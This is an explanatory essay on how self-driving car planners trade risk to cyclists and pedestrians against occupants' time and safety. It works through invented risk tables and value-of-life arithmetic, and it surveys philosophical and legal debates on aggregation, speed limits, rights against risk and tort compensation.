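# Self-driving cars that put other road users at risk for their occupants' benefit: the ethical and legal limits

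## How a self-driving car moves danger from one person to another

A self-driving car, or automated vehicle (AV), is a vehicle whose software performs the whole driving task, at least in some conditions. Throughout every trip, the software adjusts the car's speed, its gap to the car in front and its position in the lane. These engineering settings also determine how much danger falls on the occupants, meaning anyone riding in the car, and how much falls on outsiders, meaning everybody else on the road. Outsiders include people in other vehicles and people with no vehicle body around them, such as pedestrians and cyclists, whom road-safety specialists call vulnerable road users. The ethical and legal problem is how far a car may raise the danger to outsiders so that its occupant arrives sooner, rides more comfortably or is better protected.

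### Who is driving

Many cars can steer and brake for themselves without being AVs. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) classifies the systems by what the human has to do. In driver assistance, which it labels "You Drive, You Monitor", the software may handle steering and speed together, but a human supervises throughout and stays legally responsible. NHTSA labels the highest levels of automation "When Engaged, System Drives, You Ride". Systems between these levels do all the driving but may ask the human to take over.

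Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" when its equipment controls it and nobody is watching the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Waymo's driverless taxis meet this definition. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is driver assistance despite its name, and Tesla wrote in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Helps a Customer Maintain Independence* (2026) that "the vehicle is not autonomous."

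If a self-driving car passes too close to a cyclist, the passenger did not choose the gap and usually could not have changed it. Driver-assistance software also chooses speeds and gaps, so it makes the same trade-offs, but a supervising driver can override its choices and is partly responsible for them.

### How the software weighs safety against speed

The motion planner is the software that chooses the car's path and speed. Roughly, it generates candidate paths for the next few seconds, predicts where everyone nearby will be, scores each path, and sends the best one to the steering and brakes, then repeats the process a moment later. Engineers call the scoring formula a cost function, and the best path is the one with the lowest score. According to *Optimization-based lane-changing trajectory planning in mixed traffic* (2026), the formula typically adds up driving safety, ride comfort and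 travel efficiency, each with its own weight.

Changing the weights in a self-driving car's planner can change how it drives, even if the road and traffic stay the same. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026) built a planner that penalises a path for drifting from its lane, missing the target speed, steering or accelerating sharply, and risking a collision. In simulation, a language model adjusted the weights on these penalties when a passenger made a request such as "Please be quick".

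A second research planner, described in *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), first rejects any path on which it predicts an at-fault collision within two seconds. It ranks the rest mainly by a weighted average, with published weights of 7 for time to collision, 5 for progress along the route and 2 for comfort. (This score is a cost with the sign reversed, so the highest wins.) Suppose, as an invented example, that two paths pass every check and both score 0.8 out of 1 for comfort. The slower one would leave 2.7 seconds before a collision if everyone held course, which scores 0.9 for time to collision, and it scores 0.6 for progress. The faster one would leave 2.1 seconds, which scores 0.7, and it scores 1 for progress. The slower path averages 0.78 and the faster one 0.82, so the car takes the faster path, even though it has the smaller safety margin. The planner is working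 as designed, because its weights let extra progress make up for a smaller margin.

### Twenty centimetres between a cyclist and a lorry

Here, "risk" means the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a broken wrist may therefore be a smaller risk than a one-in-ten-thousand chance of death.

In this example, a car is about to pass between a cyclist and a lorry. All the numbers are invented. Severity is scored on a scale where a death counts as 100. If the car touches the cyclist, the cyclist suffers 50 on average and the occupant nothing. If it touches the lorry, the occupant suffers 20 and the lorry driver 1. The planner can keep the car in the middle of the gap or move it 20 cm to either side.

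| Position of the car | Cyclist hit, per million passes | Lorry hit, per million passes | Risk to cyclist | Risk to occupant | Risk to lorry driver | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the gap | 4 | 4 | 200 | 80 | 4 | 284 |
| 20 cm towards the lorry | 2 | 7 | 100 | 140 | 7 | 247 |
| 20 cm towards the cyclist | 7 | 2 | 350 | 40 | 2 | 392 |

When a self-driving car is between a lorry and a cyclist, moving towards the cyclist halves the occupant's risk but raises the cyclist's by three quarters. Moving towards the lorry has the opposite effect, so no position is safest for everyone.

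The table also shows why the definition has to include severity. If the planner only counted collisions, it would stay in the middle (eight per million, against nine for either shift) and would treat the two shifts as equally good. With severity included, the shift towards the lorry has the lowest total despite the extra collision, because it replaces injuries to cyclists with scraped cars and shaken occupants. The collision term in the planner that Martinez-Baselga and colleagues built does leave out severity, and records only the probability of hitting anyone.

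The total does not show who bears the risk. The occupant might reasonably ask why 247 is better than 284 when their own share of the risk has gone up.

When a self-driving car shifts risk towards a cyclist in a single pass, the added danger is tiny. The cyclist's chance of being hit might rise from four in a million to seven in a million. But if a fleet running the same code makes ten million such passes, about thirty more cyclists will be hit.

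In *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning*, a patent granted in June 2013, the Google engineers Dolgov and Urmson described a car that calculates a sideways distance to keep from each nearby object and gives each distance a weight. The car leaves extra room for cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians because a collision would hurt them more, and for lorries because they tend to wobble. With a lorry on one side and a small car on the other, it moves off centre, towards the small car. The distance to a pedestrian can be a hard limit that the software may never break, while the distance to a guard rail or a small car can be a soft limit that it may break when space runs short. The patent shows that engineers had recognised the choice of whom to give more room and had written down a way of making it, but a patent describes what a company might build, so it doesn't prove that any car on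 the road drove that way.

### Two kinds of trade, and plain malfunction

In the lorry example, the car could instead have dropped back and waited behind the cyclist until the lorry had gone. That would have removed nearly all of the risk to all three people and delayed the occupant by perhaps ten seconds. A car that squeezes through anyway makes a convenience trade, which raises the risk to outsiders to save its occupant time or make the ride more comfortable. If it also edges towards the cyclist to stay clear of the lorry, it adds a protection trade, which raises the risk to outsiders to lower the occupant's own.

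Convenience trades and protection trades are worth distinguishing because the occupant has different things at stake in each. In a convenience trade, the car puts someone's safety at risk to save the occupant a few seconds or give them a smoother ride. In a protection trade, it puts someone else's bodily safety at risk to protect the occupant's. A single manoeuvre can involve both, as this one does, and a convenience trade often raises the occupant's own risk as well.

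If a self-driving car's sensors miss a cyclist altogether, the system has malfunctioned, and nobody has traded the cyclist's safety for anything. A trade happens when the software works as intended. In *Macabre Ethical Dilemmas*, the urban planner Antonio Loro (2016) gives the example of a Tesla crash in May 2016, in which neither the Autopilot driver-assistance software nor the driver seems to have slowed for a lorry turning across the car's path. He sees no sign of an ethical dilemma there. Sometimes, though, a trade is hard to tell from a malfunction. Suppose a company adjusts its detection software so that the car is slower to brake for ambiguous shapes, because needless braking annoys passengers. When the software later misses a pedestrian, the miss will look like a malfunction, but it is partly the result of the company's choice to trade pedestrians' safety for passengers' convenience.

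### Where the trades turn up

Driving fast past parked cars is probably the clearest case. Loro imagines a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van on a narrow street, where a slower car could simply brake and would face no dilemma. As a rough calculation, suppose the pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead and the car takes half a second to react, then brakes hard at 8 metres per second squared. From 30 km/h, it stops in about 8.5 metres. From 50 km/h, it is still travelling at about 43 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian. Over a 100-metre row of parked cars, the higher speed saves the occupants just under five seconds.

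The other everyday cases have the same shape:

- **Following distance.** A shorter gap uses less road and may discourage others from cutting in. If the car ahead brakes suddenly, its occupants have less chance of escaping a shunt from behind.
- **Overtaking a cyclist.** The car can wait for a wide space or go now through a narrow one. If it goes now, it still has to split the space between the cyclist and the oncoming traffic.
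- **Entering a gap.** A car that joins a motorway through a small gap saves its occupant a wait and makes the driver behind brake.
- **A late amber light.** Carrying on spares the occupant a red light and a hard stop. It also leaves the car in the junction when cross traffic or people on foot may be setting off.

When a car merges, other cars respond to it. Loro points out that if most manufacturers program their cars to be cautious, one manufacturer can program its cars to be aggressive, and the cautious ones will always let them in. The aggressive cars' passengers then travel faster than ever, and everyone else's journeys take longer.

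In Berk's *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (2024), a Wall Street Journal article, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, the technology chief of the driving-software supplier Mobileye, says the trade-off between safety and speed affects "99% of the moral questions" about these vehicles. The figure is a manner of speaking, but four of Mobileye's five driving rules concern this trade-off: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way by force, and be careful where you can't see far. The fifth is to avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another. Shalev-Shwartz adds that Mobileye can tune the software so that a sports car drives more aggressively than a minivan.

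### From the trolley problem to everyday risk

For a long time, the public argument about self-driving cars was mostly about a much rarer case, an automated version of the trolley problem. In the original, which the philosopher Philippa Foot devised in the 1960s, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone steers it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the automated version, a car must either hit five pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger.

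Critics objected to using this as a guide to design for several reasons. A real car has more than two options and can only estimate the outcome of each. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has also doubted that the situation can arise as described, because a car going slowly enough to choose its victim can generally stop, and one going too fast to stop probably lacks the control to choose. Writing for general readers, Himmelreich called extreme situations "a distraction" from the mundane ones that raise the hard questions.

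Basl and Behrends (2020), in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, make what seems to me the better objection, which holds even if crash dilemmas can happen. They point out that self-driving cars rely on machine learning, in which software derives its own procedure from training examples, so nobody can set the behaviour for one scene in isolation. They imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants half the training data to consist of unavoidable crashes because getting those right matters so much. The other replies that such training could make the car worse at ordinary driving and so cause more crashes. If the second programmer is right, the design that saves the most lives might, in some freak case, swerve into five people and spare one. The designers would still have followed their principle, because they applied it to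 the whole range of driving, which is what they can actually choose.

Many researchers therefore turned to risk management, which involves listing what might happen, multiplying the probability of each outcome by its severity, and comparing the options. The cyclist-and-lorry table uses this method, which accounts for uncertainty and applies on every street.

Crash dilemmas are still useful, though. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes how pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another even though no real gas is ideal. An imagined crash can likewise isolate one morally relevant feature. In Keeling's test case, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and an AV could ram the motorcyclist and save the crowd, or merely brake. If reducing harm were all that mattered, the AV would have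 to ram. Most people will think it is allowed to merely brake, so something besides the amount of harm must count, perhaps the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Keeling also argues that probabilities alone can't rank the options. Somebody first has to say what makes one outcome worse than another, and imagined cases help with that.

I find this convincing, and it undercuts the critics less than it might seem to. Basl and Behrends also accept that trolley cases can test principles, but they deny that a verdict about a tram settles what a car should do in a similar-looking scene. Philosophers haven't settled the matter, and Nyholm (2023) still describes the comparison as controversial in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. In the lane example, though, it is fairly clear that engineers can estimate how often the car will touch the cyclist,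 and that those estimates can't settle whether a unit of risk to the cyclist should count the same as a unit of risk to the person who ordered the ride.

### What changes when software makes the choice

Human drivers make all of these trades too, mostly without noticing. We rarely blame a driver for choosing badly in half a second, but, as Loro observes, a programmer has plenty of time to think about what the car should do. The gap the car leaves a cyclist results from work that people finished months earlier.

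Those people work for a company with its own interests, and the cyclist isn't one of its customers. A robotaxi that hurries can carry more paying passengers in a day, as Berk notes, though possibly with more danger.

The third difference is that outsiders can, at least in principle, inspect the trade. In a planner like Mosaic, the exchange rate is a short list of numbers, and an investigator can trace why the software rejected one path and chose another. No one can look up how many seconds a human driver would accept in return for a given risk to a pedestrian. Regulators have also begun to ask for evidence of what cars do on the road. The global rules that a UN forum adopted in June 2026 require automated vehicles to store safety-relevant data for oversight, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

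How much an inspector would learn depends on how the company built the software. Some planners learn by trial and error, earning a numerical reward for good driving, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that designers usually write that reward as a weighted sum of factors including safety, efficiency and comfort. An inspector can read these weights, but they were used to train the planner, and its finished behaviour may not reflect them exactly. Other planners learn by imitating recorded human driving, including whatever trade-offs the drivers made, and may have no explicit weights at all. For those, an inspector has to measure how much room the car leaves cyclists over thousands of passes, as a researcher would with human drivers.

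## Whether many small savings of time can outweigh a death

A self-driving car's planner that gives up some safety margin to travel faster makes the same kind of trade as a government that sets a speed limit. Lower limits would save lives, but governments mostly leave them where they are because people want shorter journeys, and hardly anyone thinks this is monstrous. If a society may accept some deaths so that millions of people arrive a little sooner, it isn't obvious why a car may not take a slightly higher risk for the same reason.

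### The argument from speed limits

The philosopher Alastair Norcross worked out this argument in defence of a much stranger claim. Consequentialists hold that whether an act is permissible depends only on how good its results are. Their critics point out that, if so, there must be some number of mild headaches that would justify killing an innocent person to cure them. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, accepts that conclusion and replies that most people already believe something very like it about roads. Turned towards cars, the argument goes like this:

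1. A national speed limit of 50 mph in the United States would very probably prevent many deaths a year.
2. What people would lose is mainly convenience.
3. Even so, there is no moral obligation to impose such a limit.
4. So it can be permissible to let some people die for the sake of small conveniences to a great many others.
5. A self-driving car that takes slightly more risk to save its occupant time makes the same trade, and nothing morally important separates the two cases.
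6. So the car may make the trade too.

The first four steps are Norcross's, and the last two extend them to cars. Step 1 is fairly safe to accept. After Texas raised its speed limits in the 1990s, traffic deaths rose by 17 per cent, or more than 40 a month, according to a newspaper report that the philosopher Frank Fair cites in *Trading Lives*. However, a before-and-after comparison can't show that the new limits caused the whole increase. Some people will deny step 3 and say that a 50 mph limit is a duty. Norcross warns that the same reasoning then applies at 40 mph, at 30, and eventually to private cars altogether.

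Most of the difficulty is in step 5. Norcross considers eight ways in which speed limits might differ from killing someone to cure headaches, and rejects them all. Several concern how little anyone knows about the victims. Nobody can say which people would still be alive under a lower limit, and there may be no fact about which people they are. Norcross imagines two prisoners waiting in separate cells for poison gas. A computer is about to pick one at random and spare him, but an official unplugs it and both die. Nobody can say which prisoner the official killed, because the computer never picked, yet the act is as bad as killing one person. Norcross also rejects the difference that deaths from higher limits are very likely rather than certain. Few people would feel better about the headache case if the victim had to play Russian roulette with a revolver that had 999 of its 1,000 chambers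 loaded.

Other proposed differences are that the victims could vote, enjoy fast roads themselves, and chose to travel. But children can't vote, and some victims voted for lower limits. Many people can reach a shop or a doctor only by road. Some of the dead are pedestrians, who got nothing from the cars' speed. These replies are good. Norcross uses the pedestrian to show that the speed limit is no easier to defend than the headache case, but a reader could just as well conclude that the speed limit needs a better defence than it usually gets. The worry is greater with a self-driving car, since nobody outside the company voted on its cost function.

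The last two differences are that a government with a high speed limit only lets people die, and doesn't intend their deaths. Norcross points out that even if killing is worse than letting die, this blocks the argument only if one killing is worse than *any* number of deaths allowed. In that case it would be wrong for a sharpshooter to kill one man to stop a bomb about to destroy all humanity, including that man. If killing is only ten or a hundred times worse, the trade needs a larger benefit to justify it but isn't ruled out. This matters for step 5, because a car that hits a cyclist is closer to killing than a legislature that sets a high speed limit, even though nobody intended the collision.

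### Benefits too small to count

T. M. Scanlon gives the best-known case on the other side. Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room where he works, and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, which will upset millions of viewers. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, takes it as clear that we should rescue Jones, and the number of viewers seems to make no difference.

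Scanlon's contractualism offers an explanation. It holds that an act is wrong if it would break any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that people may object to a rule only on their own behalf, so complaints are compared one at a time. Jones can complain of agony, and each viewer can complain of missing a quarter of an hour. The million viewers have no further joint complaint, because none of them misses more than that.

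Comparing complaints strictly in this way gives odd results in other cases, though. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a woman and a million other people who would all die at 30 without help. We could either give the woman another forty years or give everyone, including her, five more. Her complaint at not getting the forty years would be larger than anyone else's, so the strict view favours helping her alone, a conclusion Parfit thought clearly false.

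Many philosophers therefore take a middle position called limited aggregation, which allows harms to be added together when they are close enough in seriousness to the harm on the other side. Frances Kamm, whose work Fair draws on, calls goods that are too small to count "irrelevant utilities". For instance, a cure for a third person's sore throat should not decide which of two dying people gets the only dose of a drug. Kamm does allow saving several people instead of one, on the grounds that one death on each side balances out and the remaining deaths decide the matter.

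Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, takes up Alex Voorhoeve's test for when a harm is too small to be added up against a greater one. It is too small if the person facing it would have a duty to bear it to spare someone else the greater harm. Anyone would have a duty to bear a headache to save a stranger's life, so no number of headaches can outweigh the life. But nobody has a duty to give up both legs to save a stranger, so the loss of enough pairs of legs might outweigh a life. Fair makes much the same point with a billion people who would each feel a tiny twinge unless one man dies. Each of them has a duty to bear the twinge, so it would be peculiar to kill the man for their benefit.

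Kauppinen applies the idea to driving in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* A driver must risk either permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or setting off a rock slide that would destroy a thousand people's parked cars but injure nobody. The two outcomes are equally likely. Kauppinen says the driver should risk the rock slide. The principle is to minimise the sum of expected harms, but to count a harm only if the claim it supports is strong enough relative to the competing claims. The owners' claims to their cars are too weak compared with the cyclist's claim to a working arm, so they don't count, even when there are a thousand of them.

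Norcross has a serious argument against any such cut-off. One death is less bad than some very large number of mutilations. That many mutilations are less bad than some larger number of slightly lesser injuries, and so on down through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If each step holds, and if "better than" is transitive, as "taller than" is, then one death is less bad than some enormous number of headaches. To reject this conclusion, one has to find a step at which no number of the lesser harms outweighs the greater, or deny that "better than" is transitive, and both options are hard to accept.

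Limited aggregation has unwelcome implications. Lazar concedes that, on the usual versions, whether to save some people's legs or a larger number of people's fingers can depend on whether saving a life is also an option, even when nobody would choose that option. Lazar's own version avoids that result but has similar ones, which Lazar argues are tolerable. Philosophers remain divided on whether these results are worse than leaving Jones on the floor, which is a matter of judgement.

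### Whether the view forbids all driving

Kauppinen's driver is certain to expose somebody to serious damage within seconds, whereas a car that travels at 55 km/h instead of 50 will almost certainly hurt nobody. A moral view about harms has to cover small chances of harm too, and *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (Fried, 2015) sets out a dilemma that this creates for contractualism.

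If people judge a rule by how it will actually turn out for them, no rule that permits driving is acceptable. Someone will be killed under any such rule, and that person would reject it if they knew this in advance. Other people's convenience could not justify the death to them. The same reasoning forbids building bridges. If people instead judge a rule by their prospects beforehand, each sees a tiny risk and a modest benefit, and most will accept. But they will accept roughly the rules that do best for people in total, which means adding up benefits and harms across people, as contractualists wanted to avoid doing. Fried concludes that ordinary risky conduct can be governed only by principles that let small benefits to many justify a risk of grave harm to one.

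Norcross (1998) opens a later paper, *Great harms from small benefits grow*, the same way, with the claim that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since on average five of them would die. A one-in-a-million risk of dying also seems better than a day-long headache. Together, these claims imply that one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

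A person's complaint against a risk does not depend only on their prospects, as an example from Steuwer shows. To stop a deadly pathogen, a government must release one of two hazards. One will cause Bob Johnson, a man in Florida, to lose a leg. The other will drift over forty million Californians and kill exactly one, a person with an unidentified genetic predisposition. If only prospects mattered, each Californian's one-in-forty-million chance of death would look trivial beside a lost leg, which would seem to wrongly imply that the government should choose the death. Steuwer argues that the vulnerable Californian already exists and faces certain death, whether or not anyone knows their name, and so has a full-strength complaint. If a truly random process picked the victim after the decision, nobody would already face certain death, and Steuwer would permit the release. Most road deaths look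 more like this random case. A car that cut its safety margins at the particular expense of people who walk slowly would be closer to the first case.

Lazar's approach is more useful for driving because it starts from judgments that any workable theory must support. People may drive to the shop for popcorn and chocolate, or take a painkiller for a mild headache before driving, even though in rare cases its side effects could cause a crash. They may keep doing such things for years, even though in a large population somebody will eventually die as a result. But no number of headaches should justify exposing one person to a high chance of death. Lazar finds that neither prospects nor outcomes alone support all these judgments, and so combines them. The resulting test is how much risk one person could be required to bear to spare others their expected harm.

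If something like this works, limited aggregation permits most ordinary driving. It forbids a manoeuvre that puts a particular person in serious danger for other people's convenience, however many of them are waiting. The length of the queue behind a car can't justify a one-in-ten chance of crushing a cyclist. It is hard to say which rule applies to the wide range of risks between that and driving a few kilometres per hour faster. Lazar's own examples are far apart, with one chance in 100,000 at the low end and nine in ten at the high end.

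### The price of 65 seconds

For low risks, then, even people who dislike adding up small benefits may have to do so. Economists do this openly. Autor (2004), in *Safety Regulation and Value of a Statistical Life*, treats safety as a good that people obtain by giving up time, money or convenience, and says they can obtain too much of it.

Weighing saved time against deaths requires putting a monetary value on both. The value of a statistical life is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $13 million. This isn't the amount any of them would accept in exchange for dying. For time, Fair reports that the economist Robert Hahn valued a traveller's hour at $20 in a study of airport security.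 At that rate, an extra half-hour of queuing for 500 million passengers came to $5 billion a year, or about $135 million for each life saved, even if the checks prevented every death from terrorism.

A self-driving car would take 720 seconds to travel 10 km at 50 km/h and about 655 seconds at 55 km/h. The 65 seconds saved are worth about 36 cents at Hahn's rate. Dividing 36 cents by $13 million gives a break-even risk of about 2.8 in 100 million. The time saved is worth more than the added risk if the faster trip raises the chance of a death by less than that.

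A common rule of thumb in road-safety research is that deaths rise with the fourth power of average speed. Raising average speed by 10 per cent therefore multiplies deaths by 1.1⁴, or about 1.46. If there are 5 deaths per billion kilometres at the lower speed, a 10 km trip carries a 5 in 100 million chance of a death, and the extra speed adds about 2.3 in 100 million. At $13 million a life, this added risk costs 30 cents, which is six cents less than the value of the time saved.

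Six cents is not much of a margin, as the table shows. Each row changes one input and keeps the rest.

| Input changed | Value of time saved | Cost of added deaths | Faster trip worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 cents | 30 cents | Yes |
| Time worth $40 an hour | 73 cents | 30 cents | Yes |
| Time worth $15 an hour | 27 cents | 30 cents | No |
| A life valued at $16 million | 36 cents | 37 cents | No |
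| 7.5 deaths per billion km | 36 cents | 45 cents | No |
| Deaths rise with the power 1.5 | 36 cents | 10 cents | Yes |

Nearly all of these inputs could reasonably be changed. Hahn's $20 dates from 1996, and US prices have roughly doubled since, so about $40 may be more appropriate today. But Hahn was valuing the time of air passengers in a queue. Someone in a self-driving car can read or sleep, so saving a minute may be worth much less to them than to a driver. The harms of the faster trip outweigh its benefits if time is worth less than about $16.60 an hour. The baseline death rate matters as much, because any rate above 6 deaths per billion kilometres reverses the result, and the recent US average is roughly 7.5.

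The relation between speed and deaths is the least certain input. ACCESS Magazine reports an estimate by Kara Kockelman and colleagues at the University of Texas that a road with a 65 mph limit has 28 per cent more deaths than one with a 55 mph limit, mostly because crashes there are more likely to be fatal. If cars drove 10 mph faster, this would imply that deaths rise with speed to the power of only about 1.5. But drivers rarely speed up by the whole change in the limit. If they went 4 mph faster, the same 28 per cent would imply a power of about 3.5, close to the fourth-power rule of thumb. These figures also come from highways and may not apply to town streets, where there are people on foot. The fourth-power rule describes what happens when all the traffic speeds up, so it may overstate or understate the danger of one car going faster than those around it.

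The sum also leaves out people who are injured but survive. If the extra injuries and fuel on this trip cost more than six cents, the original answer reverses.

An engineer could put these prices into a cost function, at about half a cent per second of delay and $13 million per expected death. This would make the exchange rate between time and lives explicit, unlike weights that somebody tuned until the ride felt right. The engineer couldn't use this arithmetic to determine whether 55 is acceptable and 50 overcautious, but it is better suited to catching large errors. For example, under any of the assumptions in the table, saving a minute doesn't justify taking on ten times the break-even risk.

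Fair suggests that opponents of adding-up could accept such trades by denying that time is a mere convenience. Lost time means lost production, and poorer people die younger, so a very low speed limit might cause more deaths than it prevents. That would be a trade of lives for lives, which Kamm allows. The argument then depends on how much lost wealth it takes to cause a death. Fair cites an estimate of $7.5 million by the decision analyst Ralph Keeney. At that rate, the 36 cents saved on the trip would prevent about 4.8 deaths per 100 million trips, twice as many as the extra speed causes. Fair also cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, whose figure is $50 million. At that rate, the time saved would prevent only 0.7 deaths, fewer than the extra speed causes. The argument also works only if people use the extra minute productively. Fair doubts that the time saved in Texas was worth 40 deaths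 a month.

### Who gets the minute

With the original inputs, there would be one extra death for every 43 million of these trips. Each trip would save 65 seconds, so together they would save about 90 years of travelling time. No one person receives those 90 years, though the exchange looks reasonable because the total is longer than most lives. A commuter who makes 500 such trips a year saves about nine hours and adds roughly one chance in 86,000 that somebody dies.

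The person who dies may well not be the commuter. The economist Arthur van Benthem, in *Do We Need Speed Limits on Freeways?*, separates the costs to a driver who speeds up, such as fuel and the driver's own injuries, from the costs to others, including pollution and other people's injuries. The driver gets the time saved, but other people bear some of the costs. The worked sum doesn't show this because it adds everyone's gains and losses together.

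Suppose that half of the added risk falls on the occupant and half on outsiders. The speed with the lowest combined cost of time and deaths is about 54.5 km/h if the calculation includes everyone's risk, but about 63 km/h if it includes only the occupant's time and risk. A company that sincerely believed in cost-benefit analysis, but counted only its customer, would therefore choose 63 km/h, where the total cost to everyone is higher than at 50 km/h. The better the car protects its occupant, the wider the gap between the two speeds becomes, because the occupant bears less of the risk that the extra speed creates.

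Even a full count of costs and benefits treats saved time and deaths as the same kind of thing. Kauppinen's thousand parked cars, at $20,000 each, come to $20 million. That is more than the value assigned to a life, so the count implies that the driver should kill the cyclist to save the cars. Hardly anyone will accept that conclusion. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, argues that both law and ordinary moral reasoning put avoiding serious harm ahead of providing benefits. A severe injury damages a person's ability to pursue almost any aim, whereas a late arrival disrupts an evening at most. American safety rules often demand more precaution than a cost-benefit sum would, and Keating thinks they are right to. On this view, time savings valued at 36 cents don't automatically outweigh a risk of death valued at 30 cents. People outside the car also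 ride in cars on other days and so share the benefits, but whether that matters is more a question of fairness than of totals.

### Tolerated or justified

Fair calls Norcross's argument a tu quoque, a reply that accuses the critic of the same fault. Even if nobody can justify today's speed limits without adding up conveniences, it doesn't follow that adding them up is right, since every theory on offer may be inadequate and the speed limits may be too high. *Headaches* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, has the same weakness. It defends trading a terrible death for billions of tiny benefits on the ground that "we do this everyday", since coal miners die to produce electricity and few people feel obliged to give it up. But people have felt comfortable with many practices that they later abolished.

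Speed limits are poor evidence of a considered moral judgement. American engineers have commonly started from the speed that 85 per cent of drivers stay at or below. Researchers at UC ITS, the University of California's transport institute, trace this custom to the late 1930s and to an assumption that most drivers are careful enough to choose a safe speed. They know of no empirical study showing that the resulting limit is the safest, and they note that drivers tend to underestimate how fast they are going. A limit set this way largely reflects how people already drive, so it gives a company little basis for claiming that society has judged what a life is worth.

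Norcross can still reply that anyone who rejects the present speed limit needs to say what the right one is, and that any limit above walking pace means accepting some deaths for the sake of travel. Some trade-off between travel and safety does seem unavoidable, but that doesn't tell a planner how much safety to give up for faster travel.

Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, suggest why the rate might change with the technology. Most philosophers, they observe, take driving to be obviously permissible and would reject any theory that forbade it. They accept this assumption, but attribute it to the belief that a valuable kind of travel is impossible without the risks. They argue that when a significantly safer means to the same end is available at similar cost, people have a duty to use it, and they would count even a 5 or 10 per cent difference in the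 risk to others as significant. They direct this argument at human drivers who refuse to switch to a safer self-driving car, but the principle also applies to the car's own settings. On the worked figures, a car driving at 55 km/h imposes 46 per cent more risk than the same car at 50, and the slower speed adds 65 seconds to the passenger's journey. Bhargava and Berkey state their principle for equally convenient alternatives, but say that a very slight inconvenience would not cancel the duty if the risk were very much lower. A company that wants the faster setting would have to argue that a minute is more than a slight inconvenience, or that reducing the risk by a third is not enough of an improvement.

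## When it is fair to expose others to risk for one's own benefit

Even if a faster setting saves the passenger time that is worth more than the added danger, that doesn't explain why a pedestrian should accept the danger for the passenger's benefit. Many philosophers therefore start from the rights of the person at risk. People have a right not to be run over, so they presumably also have some right not to be put at risk of it. It is hard to say how large the risk must be to violate that right.

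### The problem of paralysis

If every chance of harm violates a right, nobody may drive, because brakes sometimes fail. Nobody may heat a house with coal either, because the smoke slightly raises the neighbours' risk of disease. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Robert Nozick raised it in 1974 when he asked how small a probability of harm could still violate someone's rights. Hansson (2004) concludes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that a right against all risk "would make human society impossible".

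The obvious solution is to set a threshold below which a risk is too small to violate anyone's rights, but Nozick saw a problem with this too. People who believe in rights usually hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If they recognise no minimum size for harms that are certain, it is unclear how they would justify a minimum probability for harms that are not. Hansson grants that a small chance of a large harm differs from a small harm, but argues that no theory of rights provides this threshold, so it has to come from elsewhere.

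Any threshold for acceptable risk is harder to apply to a fleet of self-driving cars, because a policy can fall below the threshold on each trip and still be almost certain to kill someone over many trips. Suppose a company's faster setting adds a one-in-a-hundred-million chance, on each trip, of killing somebody outside the car. Hansson reports that common proposals for a risk of death too small to worry about are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and the added risk on a single trip is far below both. But over a billion trips, the company should expect the setting to cause ten deaths, and the chance that it kills nobody is about one in 22,000.

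Hansson's solution is to treat the right not to be exposed to risk as real but defeasible, meaning that good enough reasons can override it. The question is then which reasons are good enough. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, also keeps the right but takes account of the rights of the people who impose risks. Passengers in self-driving cars, for example, have some claim to travel.

### Risks that people impose on one another

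Exposing others to risk for one's own benefit may be fair when they impose a similar risk in return. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, developed this idea for tort law, under which injured people claim compensation. Two aircraft in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither pilot owes the other anything for a collision unless one of them flew carelessly. The owner of a house under the flight path poses no danger to the aircraft, so if it crashes into the house, the pilot or the aircraft's owner must pay even if nobody was careless. Fletcher's general rule is that victims may recover for injuries from nonreciprocal risks, which are greater than, and different in kind from, the risks the victims impose in return. Other victims must bear the ordinary dangers of living among other people. Fletcher writes that "if we all drive, we must suffer the costs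 of ordinary driving."

Ruth, an imaginary pedestrian, never rides in a car. She can hardly injure anyone inside one, so the risk she faces from traffic is clearly nonreciprocal. Fletcher's test depends on what the victim was doing when the injury happened, so someone who commutes by car every day but is hit while walking to the postbox seems to have the same claim as Ruth.

However, Ruth can claim only money. Fletcher calls compensation a surrogate for equal security and says the victim has no right to have the activity stopped, since society may sometimes need to distribute risk unevenly. In a 1910 Minnesota case, a captain kept his ship tied to another man's dock through a storm, and the ship did $500 of damage to the dock. The court agreed that putting to sea would have been foolhardy but still made the ship's owner pay. By the same reasoning, a company could run its cars past Ruth on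 the faster setting as long as it paid for her injuries.

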